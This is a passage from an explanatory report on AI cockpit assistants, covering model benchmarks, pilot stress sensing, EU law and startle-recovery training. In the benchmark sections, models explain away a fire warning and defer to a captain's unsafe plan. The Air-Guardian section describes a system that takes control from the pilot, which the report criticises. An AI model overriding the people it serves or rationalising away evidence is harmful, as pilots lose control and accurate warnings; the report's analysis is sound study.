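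The benchmark tests more than advice, because the models operated the switches themselves and worked from memory, with no checklist text or way to look it up. An assistant that displays the approved checklist should leave out fewer steps, and the pilots might notice some of the omissions. In other ways the benchmark is easier than the assistant's job. The captain chose the airport, so the models never compared diversions. They also never had to get a busy person's attention, and the benchmark's light aircraft has much simpler systems than an airliner.

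A written exam would be a poor substitute for testing models in the cockpit. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro on the questions but succeeded less than half as often in the cockpit.

### Sensible in general, wrong for this aircraft

When an engine catches fire in flight, the Piper's handbook tells the pilot to open that engine's cowl flap, a small door that lets cooling air out of the engine compartment. Models often closed it instead, reasoning that less air would starve the fire of oxygen. Qwen3.7 Max made this error in 11 of its 12 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 10 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 8.

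The reasoning sounds right, and a pilot who heard it from an assistant might well agree. Models from three different companies made the same mistake for the same reason, which suggests that a second language model would be a weak check on the first. A rule taken from the handbook would catch this mistake every time.

Using a better model helps less with this problem than with others. Yuan and colleagues took the 20 tasks across the four scenarios in which at least three models had given the same kind of mistaken reason, and compared them with 20 others that were equally hard for the weakest models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 80% of its runs on the comparison tasks but only 40% on the tasks with tempting wrong answers.

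Some models also explained away evidence. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery connected, so the fire kept burning. It read the fire warning five more times, supposed the light might stay on until a reset, and then opened the vents and switched the power back on.

Giving a model the manual helps only if the model uses the right passage in its answer. *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, describes a 2025 simulator experiment in which 23 pilots flew a fully loaded Beech G36 out of a mountain airport on a very hot day. Eleven of them could question Claude 3 Opus, which could search the aircraft's manual. The manual specified taking off with the flaps up in those conditions. Only two pilots consulted the model on that flight. It told both to extend the flaps slightly, which suits most training aircraft, and both crashed.

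That model is now several generations old, and most of the pilots who ignored it also crashed, so the flap advice wasn't the only cause. But the error was the same kind as the cowl flap error in 2026. In both cases, the advice followed general knowledge instead of the rule for the specific aircraft.

### Two Stanford prototypes with pilots on board

LeRAAT, a research prototype from Stanford University, resembles the first half of the design above. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected it to a flight simulator running an Airbus A320neo. It gives no advice until a master warning sounds or a pilot asks a question. It then collects the flight data, warning messages, weather and nearby runways, and retrieves the ten most relevant manual passages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, uses these to write an answer, which appears in a window in the cockpit.

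Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in two emergencies. In one, the fuel in the two wings was out of balance on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. LeRAAT identified a possible leak and ranked the airports for a diversion. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather. LeRAAT advised the pilot to continue the approach and land, because more systems might fail if the plane stayed in the air longer.

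All three pilots singled out the comparison of nearby airports as valuable. They wanted to talk to the system instead of typing, and wanted it to use more information about runway directions and official notices of closures and hazards. Pilots who followed its advice resolved the emergency faster than those who didn't, but with only three pilots that could easily be chance, and a faster resolution isn't necessarily a safer one. Schlichting and colleagues rely on restricted prompts and the pilot's judgment to contain errors. They don't describe a separate program that checks the answer against the aircraft's limits.

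The Stanford group then tested an assistant in flight, as Beach describes in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*. In the trial, 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The assistant ran on an iPad and searched the aircraft's documents. The trial was meant to measure how the assistant affected pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of confusing failures.

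This could become some of the best evidence in the field, because the pilots flew a real aircraft both with and without the AI. In January 2026 the team was still analysing the data, as FlightGlobal also reported, and planned to publish a paper. No results seem to have appeared by early December. It will matter whether half the pilots flew with the assistant first, because if everyone flew without it first, practice alone could explain an improvement. The group has since built a version that speaks and can process images.

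### Whether the model speaks up

An assistant that only answers questions can't help a pilot who doesn't know there is a problem to ask about. In another flight in Arnold and colleagues' experiment, the engine produced too little power on the runway, and the only sign was a slightly low reading on one gauge. The pilots should have abandoned the take-off, but every pilot who had the question-answering model took off and crashed.

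The other pilots had LISA, an assistant that compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gave short, unprompted warnings. Of those pilots, 80% avoided the accident. The comparison is somewhat biased in LISA's favor, because its developers built it from accident reports and then tested it on recreated accidents. Still, timely warnings helped pilots more in this test than access to a whole manual on request.

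Wu and colleagues measured whether a model will raise a problem with its team. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, released in November 2026, has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. The model works with other AI models and one teammate who follows a script that creates a difficulty. To separate teamwork from general ability, the researchers scored each of 19 models only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts.

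One benchmark task re-enacts a December 1978 flight in which a DC-8 airliner circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 people. The model plays the flight engineer, and the captain wants another fifteen minutes to prepare the cabin. The aircraft has 5,000 pounds of fuel and burns 220 pounds a minute, so it can fly for less than 23 minutes.

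Claude Fable 5.1 worked this out and recommended starting the approach at once, with a ten-minute limit for the cabin crew. When the captain repeated the request for fifteen minutes, the model refused to prepare landing figures for that timing and warned that the engines would stop before touchdown. The captain then started the approach.

DeepSeek V4 Pro first called the blinking low-pressure lights normal and badly underestimated the fuel burn. After receiving the correct burn rate, it used that figure to calculate how much fuel would be left after ten minutes. But it never told the captain to start the approach, and it kept preparing landing figures until an engine failed.

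The table shows scores for this kind of task, keeping the team on track, and for two other aspects of teamwork that matter in a cockpit:

| Model | Keeping the team on track | Emotional intelligence | Sharing and seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 43% | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86% | 37% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85% | 37% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67% | 53% | 94% |
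| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 76% | 16% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 48% | 5% | 13% |

The top five models, which Wu and colleagues call frontier models, scored 67% to 94% for keeping a team on track but averaged only 45% for emotional intelligence. In the emotional intelligence tests, a teammate who holds an important fact gets upset and goes quiet, and the model has to notice and bring them back into the discussion. A first officer might do the same just after the captain corrects them.

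Each score rests on at most 30 tasks, so small differences between scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 67%, for example, has a 95% interval of about 15 points either way. Most of the tasks are unrelated to flying, and the teammates were scripts and language models, which are more predictable than people. The scripted captain gives way once the engineer has made the right argument enough times, which a real captain might not do.

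The open-weight models' scores are more worrying for a system that has to work offline. In one task, a jet with engine trouble must land at one of three sites, and a member of the ground team has a report that one runway is flooded but mentions it only if asked about that site. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all six runs. In the run that Wu and colleagues reproduce, it agreed to the flooded site without asking. Gemini 4 Argon asked and passed all six. Both models could pick the safe site when they had all the facts, so Kimi failed because it didn't look for them.

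Models failed in different ways depending on the task. When information was missing or a colleague stayed silent, they had recognised the problem in only 12% to 20% of failed runs. In five other aspects of teamwork, including keeping the team on track, they had recognised the problem in 63% to 88% of failed runs but then gave in or didn't follow through.

The assistant shouldn't rely on the model for either job if ordinary software can do it. A simple program can compare fuel with time to the nearest suitable runway, trigger a warning at a fixed margin and repeat it until a pilot responds. The language model can help word the warning but should not be able to delay or cancel it. The fixed list of missing factors on the diversion page similarly prompts the crew to ask about traffic, whether or not the model mentions it.

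The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and AeroCopilotBench has no results for any Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. The newest of these may well do better than the models tested, since newer models generally scored higher in Wu and colleagues' comparison. But the developer of a cockpit assistant needs results for the exact model on the aircraft, tested with its manuals, rules and hardware.

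Testing also needs many more than three runs of the same emergency. If the assistant skips a particular step once in every 20 runs on average, three runs have only a 14% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs.

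## Reading the pilot's stress, attention and emotion

After the engine failure, the imagined assistant doesn't show its comparison of airports until the pilot monitoring opens the diversion page. A badly shaken pilot might forget to open it, and an overloaded one might look at the comparison and take nothing in. Pilot-state monitoring is meant to help with this by estimating fatigue, stress, attention or incapacitation from sensors or behaviour. *Digital assistant in Aviation*, a review of assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers, covers some that measure physiological signals and adjust the level of automation to match.

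An AI adviser can change only what it shows and says, and when, but even those changes can do harm if it misreads the pilot's state.

### Conditions that need different help

"Stress" can refer to several conditions, and a response that suits one may be useless for another.

- **Startle** is the fast bodily reflex to a sudden, intense event such as a loud bang. The eyes blink and the muscles tense within about a tenth of a second. If the threat continues, the heart speeds up and breathing quickens.
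- **Surprise** is the reaction to a mismatch between what a person expected and what happens. A screen that silently goes blank can surprise a pilot without startling anyone.
- **Workload** is how much of a person's mental capacity the current tasks take up.
- **Fatigue** comes from too little sleep, long duty hours or flying when the body expects to be asleep.
- **Inattention** means that the pilot's eyes or thoughts are somewhere other than the task.
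- **Incapacitation** means that the pilot can't do the job, for example after fainting or having a stroke.
- **Emotions** such as fear and anger depend partly on how a person interprets the situation.

A startled pilot may need a few seconds, an overloaded pilot needs fewer tasks, and a tired pilot needs rest, which a display can't provide.

Startle and surprise can also occur alongside fatigue. *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* describes a keyword search of 38,655 confidential incident reports that NASA collected between 2012 and 2022. About 6.8% mentioned startle or surprise. In that group, the odds that a report involved fatigue were 1.86 times as high as in the other reports, and loss of control was 2.4 times as common. These figures are associations within the reports. Because filing was voluntary, 6.8% is not the share of flights with a startled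 pilot.

### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | How fast and how regularly the heart beats | Coffee, movement, speaking, heat, illness, medicines |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, usually on the fingers or palm | Cabin temperature, humidity, a loose sensor |
| Gaze and pupils | Where the eyes point, blinking, pupil size | Sunlight, glasses, screen brightness |
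| Brain activity | Electrical signals at the scalp, or blood oxygen near the brain's surface | Jaw and eye movements, sweat, electrical noise |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, speed and pauses | A cold, an oxygen mask, cockpit noise, speaking a second language |
| Face | Movements of the facial muscles | Talking, concentration, glare, personal habit |
| Control inputs and responses | How the pilot moves the controls, and how long replies take | Turbulence, flying technique, a more urgent task |

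Heart rate and skin conductance mostly show arousal, the body's general level of activation. Pilots dealing with an engine failure ought to be aroused, so a high reading doesn't mean they are coping badly. Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention, because a pilot can look straight at a warning and not take it in.

### Telling startle from surprise

Combining several signals might separate states that look alike on any single one. Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, using recordings from 34 people who had never flown. Each person spent seven minutes on a desktop simulation of cockpit work, watching gauges, tracking a target, answering radio calls and managing resources. After five minutes, half the participants heard a 100-decibel noise meant to startle them. The other half saw the display switch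 to reverse video and stay that way, a change meant to surprise them.

Sensors recorded the heart's electrical activity, the pulse at the ear, skin conductance and breathing. The software reduced each recording to a few figures, such as its average, maximum and number of peaks. The most accurate method trained a separate classifier on each signal and took a majority vote.

| Task for the classifier | Best average accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
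|---|---|---|
| Startle or surprise | 85.7% | 50% |
| Startle or normal state | 88.8% | 50% |
| Surprise or normal state | 89.6% | 50% |
| Startle, surprise or normal state | 74.9% | 33.3% |

These high scores come from very small test sets. Sharma and colleagues had 17 samples of each condition and held back 20% of the samples for testing. That leaves about seven samples for telling startle from surprise, and six correct answers out of seven would give the score of 85.7%. That score on a single test would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%.

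The researchers split the data into training and test sets by sample, not by person. Each person experienced only one event, so in the comparison of startle with surprise, nobody's data was in both sets. The samples of the normal state came from earlier in the same people's recordings, so in comparisons that included that state, one person's data could be in both sets. Those results are a weaker guide to how the classifier would do with a pilot whose data was not used in training.

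The headline figures are also the best of 72 combinations for each task, made up of three types of classifier, six ways of using the signals and four lengths of recording. Picking the best combination after seeing the scores tends to overstate how well it works. The classifier may also have learned to tell a loud noise from a strange picture, which isn't quite the same as telling startle from surprise. An engine that fails with a bang would cause startle and surprise at once.

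### Startled pilots who think more slowly

A detector is useful in the cockpit only if the condition it detects affects the flying. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of startle and surprise on 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew a light twin-engined aircraft alone through eight scenarios. Two were normal, and six included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a blank flight display.

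While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The speed of their correct answers over the 28 seconds after the event showed how much spare mental capacity they had. After each scenario, the pilots rated their own startle and surprise on questionnaires scored from 1 to 5, and no sensors measured either reaction.

Each extra point of startle was associated with answers 49 milliseconds slower (95% interval roughly 15 to 83). Surprise was not significantly associated with speed, and neither startle nor surprise was significantly associated with accuracy. The pilots with more flying experience slowed down less.

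After allowing for the startle and surprise ratings, the engine failure slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, more than the difference of about 200 milliseconds between the bottom and top of the startle scale. The lightning strike was the most startling event on average, yet pilots answered about as quickly as during a normal take-off. The engine failure startled them less but left them with an aircraft that was hard to control.

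A sensor that detected startle perfectly would therefore have raised more alarms about the lightning, which hardly slowed anyone, than about the engine failure.

The finding about surprise doesn't rule it out as a cause of slower answers. Pilots answered more slowly in the more surprising scenarios, but those scenarios also tended to be more startling, and Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too easy to explain. The link between startle and slower answers is also uncertain, because pilots gave their ratings after the event, and those who noticed that they had struggled may have rated themselves as more startled. A 2025 laboratory study by Schwartz and colleagues found no slowdown after a startling stimulus, and a slight improvement under heavy mental load.

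### Whether a face shows an emotion

Emotion readings are harder to validate because researchers have no independent measure of what a person feels. Software that labels a face "angry" usually learns from photographs or videos that other people have labelled. It can match those labels perfectly and still be wrong about what the person felt.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for reading six emotions from the face: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It asks whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures. People scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but they are often angry without scowling, and they also scowl when concentrating or confused. The paper concludes that a facial movement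 alone is not enough to infer an emotion.

Other researchers think this goes too far. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions were more common in particular situations, and the pattern was similar across world regions. This is evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary. However, the videos didn't record what anyone felt, and a real average pattern across millions of faces can still be of little use for reading one person at one moment.

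Facial expressions are a poor signal for a cockpit assistant whichever side of this dispute is right. The dispute is about how much faces reveal on average, but the assistant has to assess one captain frowning at a checklist in bright sunlight. Even correctly detecting fear wouldn't be enough to determine how the assistant should respond, because some frightened pilots fly very well.

Measures tied to performance are more useful. The assistant can detect that nobody has touched the checklist for 40 seconds, that the aircraft has drifted 300 feet from its selected altitude, or that a pilot has started the same step three times. Each is a problem whatever the pilot feels, and each suggests something specific for the assistant to show. But these signs appear only after performance has dropped, and they can mislead, since a pilot may have left the checklist to deal with something more important.

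### When 96% of alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. Suppose that one flight in 1,000 includes a startle strong enough to impair a pilot, and that the detector catches 90% of these but wrongly fires on 2% of the other flights. About 96% of its alarms would be false. This example is invented, and its detector is probably better than any that exists.

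Of 100,000 flights, 100 involve an impairing startle, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also gives a false alarm on 2% of the other 99,900 flights, or 1,998. The detector therefore fires on 2,088 flights, and only 90 of those alarms, about 4.3%, are real.

In general, if *p* is the share of flights with the condition, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate on other flights, then

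share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every startle would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 4.8%. Cutting false alarms would raise it far more. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

A false-alarm rate of 2% per flight is very hard to achieve. A detector that judges the pilot every ten seconds makes 720 judgments in a two-hour flight. If its errors are independent, it can meet the 2% rate only by giving a false alarm on no more than about one judgment in 36,000. If it gave a false alarm on 10% of judgments, the crew would get about 72 per flight.

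There are about 22 false alarms for every real one in the example. A response therefore makes sense only if the good it does for an impaired pilot is more than 22 times the harm it does when it goes off needlessly. That condition sorts the possible responses:

| Response to an alarm | Cost when the alarm is false | Tolerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back routine messages for a minute | Almost none, if urgent warnings still appear | Yes |
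| Highlight the next checklist step | A glance | Yes |
| Ask aloud whether the crew wants help | A few seconds, or a missed radio call | Only in quiet phases of flight |
| Tell the other pilot that a colleague is impaired | Distraction and lost trust | No, unless performance has dropped too |
| Report the pilot to the airline | Possible damage to a career | No |
| Take control of the aircraft | A possible accident | No |

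In the last row, if one needless takeover in 1,000 ended in an accident, the 1,998 false alarms would cause about two accidents in 100,000 flights. Airlines have had a little over one accident per million flights in recent years, according to their trade association, IATA. The detector would therefore make flying more than ten times as dangerous to help with 90 startles, most of which the second pilot could have dealt with.

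A larger share of alarms is real if the assistant uses the detector only during serious warnings. Suppose all the impairing startles happen on the one flight in 200 that has such a warning. On those flights, one in five pilots is impaired. If the detector's error rates stay the same, about 92% of alarms are real. But an emergency raises everyone's heart rate, so the error rates will change. If the false-alarm rate rises to 30% on those flights, the figure drops to 43%.

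That is good enough for an unobtrusive change to the screen, and perhaps for one of the calming methods that airlines already teach. But by then the aircraft's own warning has supplied most of the information. The assistant could simplify its display after every serious warning without any sensors on the pilot, so a developer should compare any detector with that simpler method.

### Air-Guardian and a takeover triggered by gaze

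The Air-Guardian prototype from MIT does let a reading of the pilot trigger an intervention. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, paired a human pilot with a neural network that can also fly the aircraft. It works in four steps:

1. The pilot and the network receive the same images.
2. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking.
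3. An algorithm produces a saliency map for the network, which highlights the parts of the image that most affected its output.
4. A further layer of software compares the two. If they match, the pilot steers. If they diverge, the guardian intervenes and takes over control.

The team tested the guardian on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a real quadrotor drone. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation*, the guardian lowered the flights' risk level and raised the success rate of reaching target points. Yin and colleagues found it particularly effective when too much information had distracted the pilot.

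A mismatch in attention is useful to detect because it could show up well before a crash, while a small correction is still enough. Auto-GCAS, the ground collision avoidance system in fighter jets, acts only when a crash is seconds away.

However, a mismatch shows only that the pilot and the network are using different parts of the scene, and the pilot may be right. After an engine failure, a good pilot looks at the engine instruments, the other pilot and perhaps smoke that the network has never learned to recognise. In the earlier comparison of advice with automatic action, pilots added most when they had information the machine lacked, and Air-Guardian can take control away at those moments.

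Conversely, the pilot's gaze and the network's saliency map can match perfectly when both are centred on the runway while another aircraft approaches from the side. A saliency map shows which pixels influenced a calculation, which is different from human attention, and the calculation itself may be wrong.

Flying a drone to a waypoint doesn't test any of this, because the pilot has little private information and a needless takeover does little harm. Even so, the handover seems to need work, since MIT News reported feedback that an indicator, such as a bar, might show more clearly when the guardian takes control. In an airliner, it would already be an emergency if the two pilots were unsure who was flying.

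An AI that only advises could use the same comparison more safely. If neither pilot has looked at a falling fuel figure for several minutes, the AI can display the figure in larger type. If the alarm is false, the pilots have only glanced at the figure unnecessarily, and they keep control.

### What EU law allows at work

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025. The cockpit is a workplace. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law's preamble justifies the ban partly by scientific concerns that such systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and don't generalise well. Barrett and her co-authors applied nearly the same three tests to faces.

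Systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt, but the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines of February 2025. It takes safety to mean protecting life and health, and it excludes general monitoring of stress levels at work, even if an employer calls it a health measure.

The ban doesn't cover fatigue detection. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from emotion recognition, giving the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. It lists surprise as an emotion but doesn't mention startle.

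This has odd results for the classifier that Sharma and colleagues built. Startle is a bodily reflex, so a startle detector might count as measuring a physical state. A surprise detector using the same sensors would count as emotion recognition and would need the safety exception. The maker of a product that reported both would be wise to assume that the whole product needs the exception.

An aid that simplifies the display during an emergency arguably serves a safety purpose. That argument no longer holds if the airline later uses the recordings to decide which first officers have the temperament to become captains. Even when the safety exception applies, the AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. The system is then subject to requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and people must be told that it is operating. Timing a pilot's response to a checklist avoids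 most of these questions as long as the software doesn't infer feelings from the delay.

### Who sees the data

A heart sensor used to detect startle can also pick up an irregular heartbeat, which could end a pilot's career. Pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and many already hide problems to protect it. *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*, a 2022 survey of 3,765 pilots by Hoffman and colleagues, found that 56% said they had avoided healthcare for this reason. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

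If pilots expect the airline or the regulator to see the readings, some will loosen the sensor, cover the camera or refuse to fly with the monitoring. Others might avoid reporting that they feel unwell in case someone compares their account with the data. The airline could then know less about its pilots than it did before the monitoring began.

The safest arrangement is to process the signals on the aircraft and delete them when the flight ends. The pilot should be able to see the readings and switch the sensors off. The airline would get no record of individual pilots. Pilots have accepted a similar arrangement for flight data, which many airlines analyse under agreements that limit who can identify the crew.

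Deleting the pilot's data can leave investigators unable to tell why the assistant changed its display just before an accident, and developers can't measure the false-alarm rate without examples. The assistant can save what it showed and the time of each alarm without saving the heartbeat data that triggered it. Developers can collect the detailed signals from volunteers in simulators, where a strange reading doesn't put anyone's licence at risk.

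### The flydubai attack and what stress sensing would miss

A recent case shows why cockpit sensors are unlikely to catch a pilot who means to crash the aircraft. On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of flydubai flight 1073 from Dubai to Tel Aviv attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe, according to prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates. Reuters' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026) reported that the aircraft plunged twice, once falling more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds. It landed safely at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

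Accounts of the rescue changed over the following days. At first, the wounded captain said he had opened the cockpit door from the floor, and a passenger claimed to have steadied the aircraft. Xinhua's *UAE says flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Israel's Ben Gurion Airport* (2026) gives the prosecutors' later version. In that version, another captain, on board to fly the return leg, noticed the door repeatedly opening and closing, went in, and subdued the co-pilot with help from a crew member and passengers. The return crew then regained control.

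The prosecutors allege that the co-pilot planned to crash into the airport's passenger terminal and had used two earlier flights to learn the route. They say he has confessed, but the investigation is still open. They also say the airline's background checks found no sign of extremist views. Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026) mentions media reports that Oman, the co-pilot's home country, had barred him from flying because of such concerns. Both claims could be true if the airline never learned of the ban.

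Nobody has published measurements of the co-pilot's stress, so we cannot know what a sensor would have shown. Pavithran (2026) reports in *flydubai incident probe* that the alleged confession describes psychological preparation for the attack. Someone who has rehearsed a plan and accepted it may be calm. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The French prosecutor said his breathing on the voice recorder sounded normal until the end. French investigators cited his probable fear of losing the right to fly as a reason for hiding a mental illness, so monitoring that increases this fear could make such cases harder to detect.

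An attacker might also be highly stressed, but so might a pilot who is going through a divorce or taking a flying test. False alarms would outnumber correct detections by much more here than for startle. Suppose one flight in ten million has a pilot who intends to crash it, and a detector identifies 90% of these pilots with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would wrongly flag about 11,000 crews for each real attacker it identified.

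If one pilot attacks the other, the victim may show the strongest signs of distress. A system that shifted authority from a pilot with alarming readings to one with steady readings could give the attacker control of the aircraft.

*Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026) reports that airline executives interviewed after the attack acknowledged that it is hard to guard against a rogue pilot. The imagined assistant could detect a 16,000-foot dive from flight data within seconds, without estimating anyone's emotions. But it could only announce the dive to two pilots, one of whom was wounded while the other was causing it.

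## Helping a startled or stressed pilot recover

Airlines already teach pilots to recover from startle without sensors or software. The methods have different names, but most follow the same order: breathe, regain an overview of the aircraft, and only then decide. Decision routines such as FOR-DEC start with the facts, which doesn't help a pilot who is too shaken to take them in. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (Masson, 2026), an article for EASA, explains that nobody can suppress the startle reflex itself. The aim is to shorten its effects and get the crew thinking again.

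### Teaching airline pilots to pause

The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM developed one of these methods for EASA. KLM's pilots already used the words "unload, roll, power" for recovering an aircraft from a dangerous attitude. EASA's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes how the researchers gave the same words a second meaning:

- **Unload.** Push back into the seat, breathe in through the nose and slowly out through the mouth, relax the muscles, and ask the other pilot by name how they are doing.
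- **Roll.** Call out what you see, hear, feel and smell, without explaining it yet.
- **Power.** Look ahead, and ask whether any information is missing or contradictory.

Pilots skip the method while their own safety or the flight path needs immediate action.

The training took about three hours, half in a classroom and half in a simulator. The number of pilots who called out their observations before interpreting them rose from 8 of 19 to 16 after the training (*p* = 0.016), the only change the researchers reported as statistically significant. There was no control group, and the pilots faced an electrical failure in the first test and a lightning strike in the last, so some of the improvement may come from the change of scenario.

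During the simulator session, the number of pilots instructors saw breathing deeply fell from 24 to 18, while the number calling out observations rose from 29 to 36 out of 41. Calling out observations may therefore have helped more than breathing.

Right after the training, 39 of 44 pilots said they would definitely or probably use the technique. Two months later, 18 answered a follow-up questionnaire. Half of them had been startled or surprised since the training, and only one of those had used the technique to control their emotions. Seven respondents had used it in other circumstances and found it calming. NLR, which sells the course, reports in *Protect your pilots against startle and surprise* that KLM has since adopted the training across all its fleets.

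### Better decisions but worse flying

The EASA study scored pilots mainly on how they carried out the technique. *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a similar method, COOL (calm down, observe, outline the problem, and lead), improves pilots' flying. Twelve airline pilots who had learned the method and twelve who had not each flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft alone through four emergencies, such as a flap jamming on one side or cargo sliding towards the tail just after take-off.

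The researchers set pass-or-fail criteria for each emergency, and these are the average shares that pilots met:

| | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The first and last differences were statistically significant. Pilots with COOL were more likely to leave a safety margin, for example by flying a longer final approach, but they were slower to stop the aircraft rolling or pitching up. They had been told that flying the aircraft came first, but when the cargo shifted, five of the eight pilots with usable recordings started calling out instrument readings before they had brought the nose back down. One took a deep breath and recited the pitch angle and altitude while the aircraft was stalling.

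COOL didn't make the pilots feel calmer either. Their average anxiety was 5.0 out of 10, compared with 3.9 in the other group, although that difference could be due to chance.

*Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) tested a shorter method that puts flying first: aviate, breathe, check. In the cargo emergency, pilots rated its usefulness 7.0 out of 10, while an earlier group had rated COOL 5.2. But the 13 pilots who learned the method did not differ significantly from the 12 who didn't in stress, mental effort or performance. The simpler method may avoid COOL's harm, but nobody has shown that it keeps COOL's benefit.

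### Why pilots skip the method when they need it

Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so it is more useful to know what they do on real flights. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 pilots at a European airline that had taught a version of the EASA technique since 2017. This "Reset Method" has five steps: announce a reset, sit back, breathe, relax the muscles and check on the other pilot.

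Of the 217 pilots who had experienced startle or surprise in flight, 85 (39%) had used the method. Most of those 85 had checked on their colleague (71%) and taken deep breaths (68%), but only 40% had relaxed their muscles and 22% had announced the reset. Seventy-one of the 85 found the method moderately or very useful.

The 132 who hadn't used it could give several reasons:

| Reason | Pilots |
|---|---|
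| Unfamiliar with the method | 56 |
| Urgent action was required | 22 |
| Not really that startled | 16 |
| Didn't recognise the startle or surprise | 13 |
| Forgot | 9 |
| Didn't expect it to help | 7 |

Some of the 56 were recalling events from before the airline introduced the method. Excluding them, about 53% of the pilots had used it. That is still probably an overestimate for the whole airline, because only about 7% of its pilots answered and instructors were overrepresented.

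Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox", in which the method is hardest to apply when it would help most. Pilots expected it to be especially difficult while recovering the aircraft from a dangerous attitude or making an emergency descent. Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues also found in *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events* (2025) that lack of time was the main barrier to using a breathing method in critical events.

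But skipping it isn't always a mistake. Given COOL's effect on aircraft control, a pilot who levels the wings first and forgets to breathe arguably has the right priorities. Skipping it becomes a problem when the pilot keeps rushing after the aircraft is under control.

Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten pilots from the same airline for *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. Some crews had reduced the method to asking "are you ok?" One pilot described a colleague who got "a bit stuck" and had to be coaxed into sharing information. Others mentioned a "tough-guy culture" that made it hard to admit to being startled. Software could at least prompt both pilots to check on each other, so that neither has to single out a colleague who looks shaken.

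### FOCUS, an assistant for a pilot flying alone

A pilot flying alone has no colleague to ask. FOCUS, a research assistant from a group of French aerospace institutions in Toulouse, is for this case. Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, in *FOCUS*, describe three kinds of help:

- A green glow around the screens and green cockpit lighting brighten as the pilot should breathe in and dim as the pilot should breathe out. Each cycle lasts ten seconds.
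- A wristband vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a calm heartbeat.
- Coloured boxes mark instruments the pilot has neglected. The software gives each reading a score that drops with the time since the pilot last looked at it, depending on how important it is and how fast it is changing. A low score brings up a caution box and a lower one a red warning box. An eye tracker removes the box when the pilot looks.

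Five professional pilots tried FOCUS alone in an Airbus A320 simulator. All five flew an approach in which lightning struck with a loud bang and disconnected the automatic systems. Three also had a cargo shift after take-off. FOCUS didn't yet have a working startle detector, so an experimenter stood in for it.

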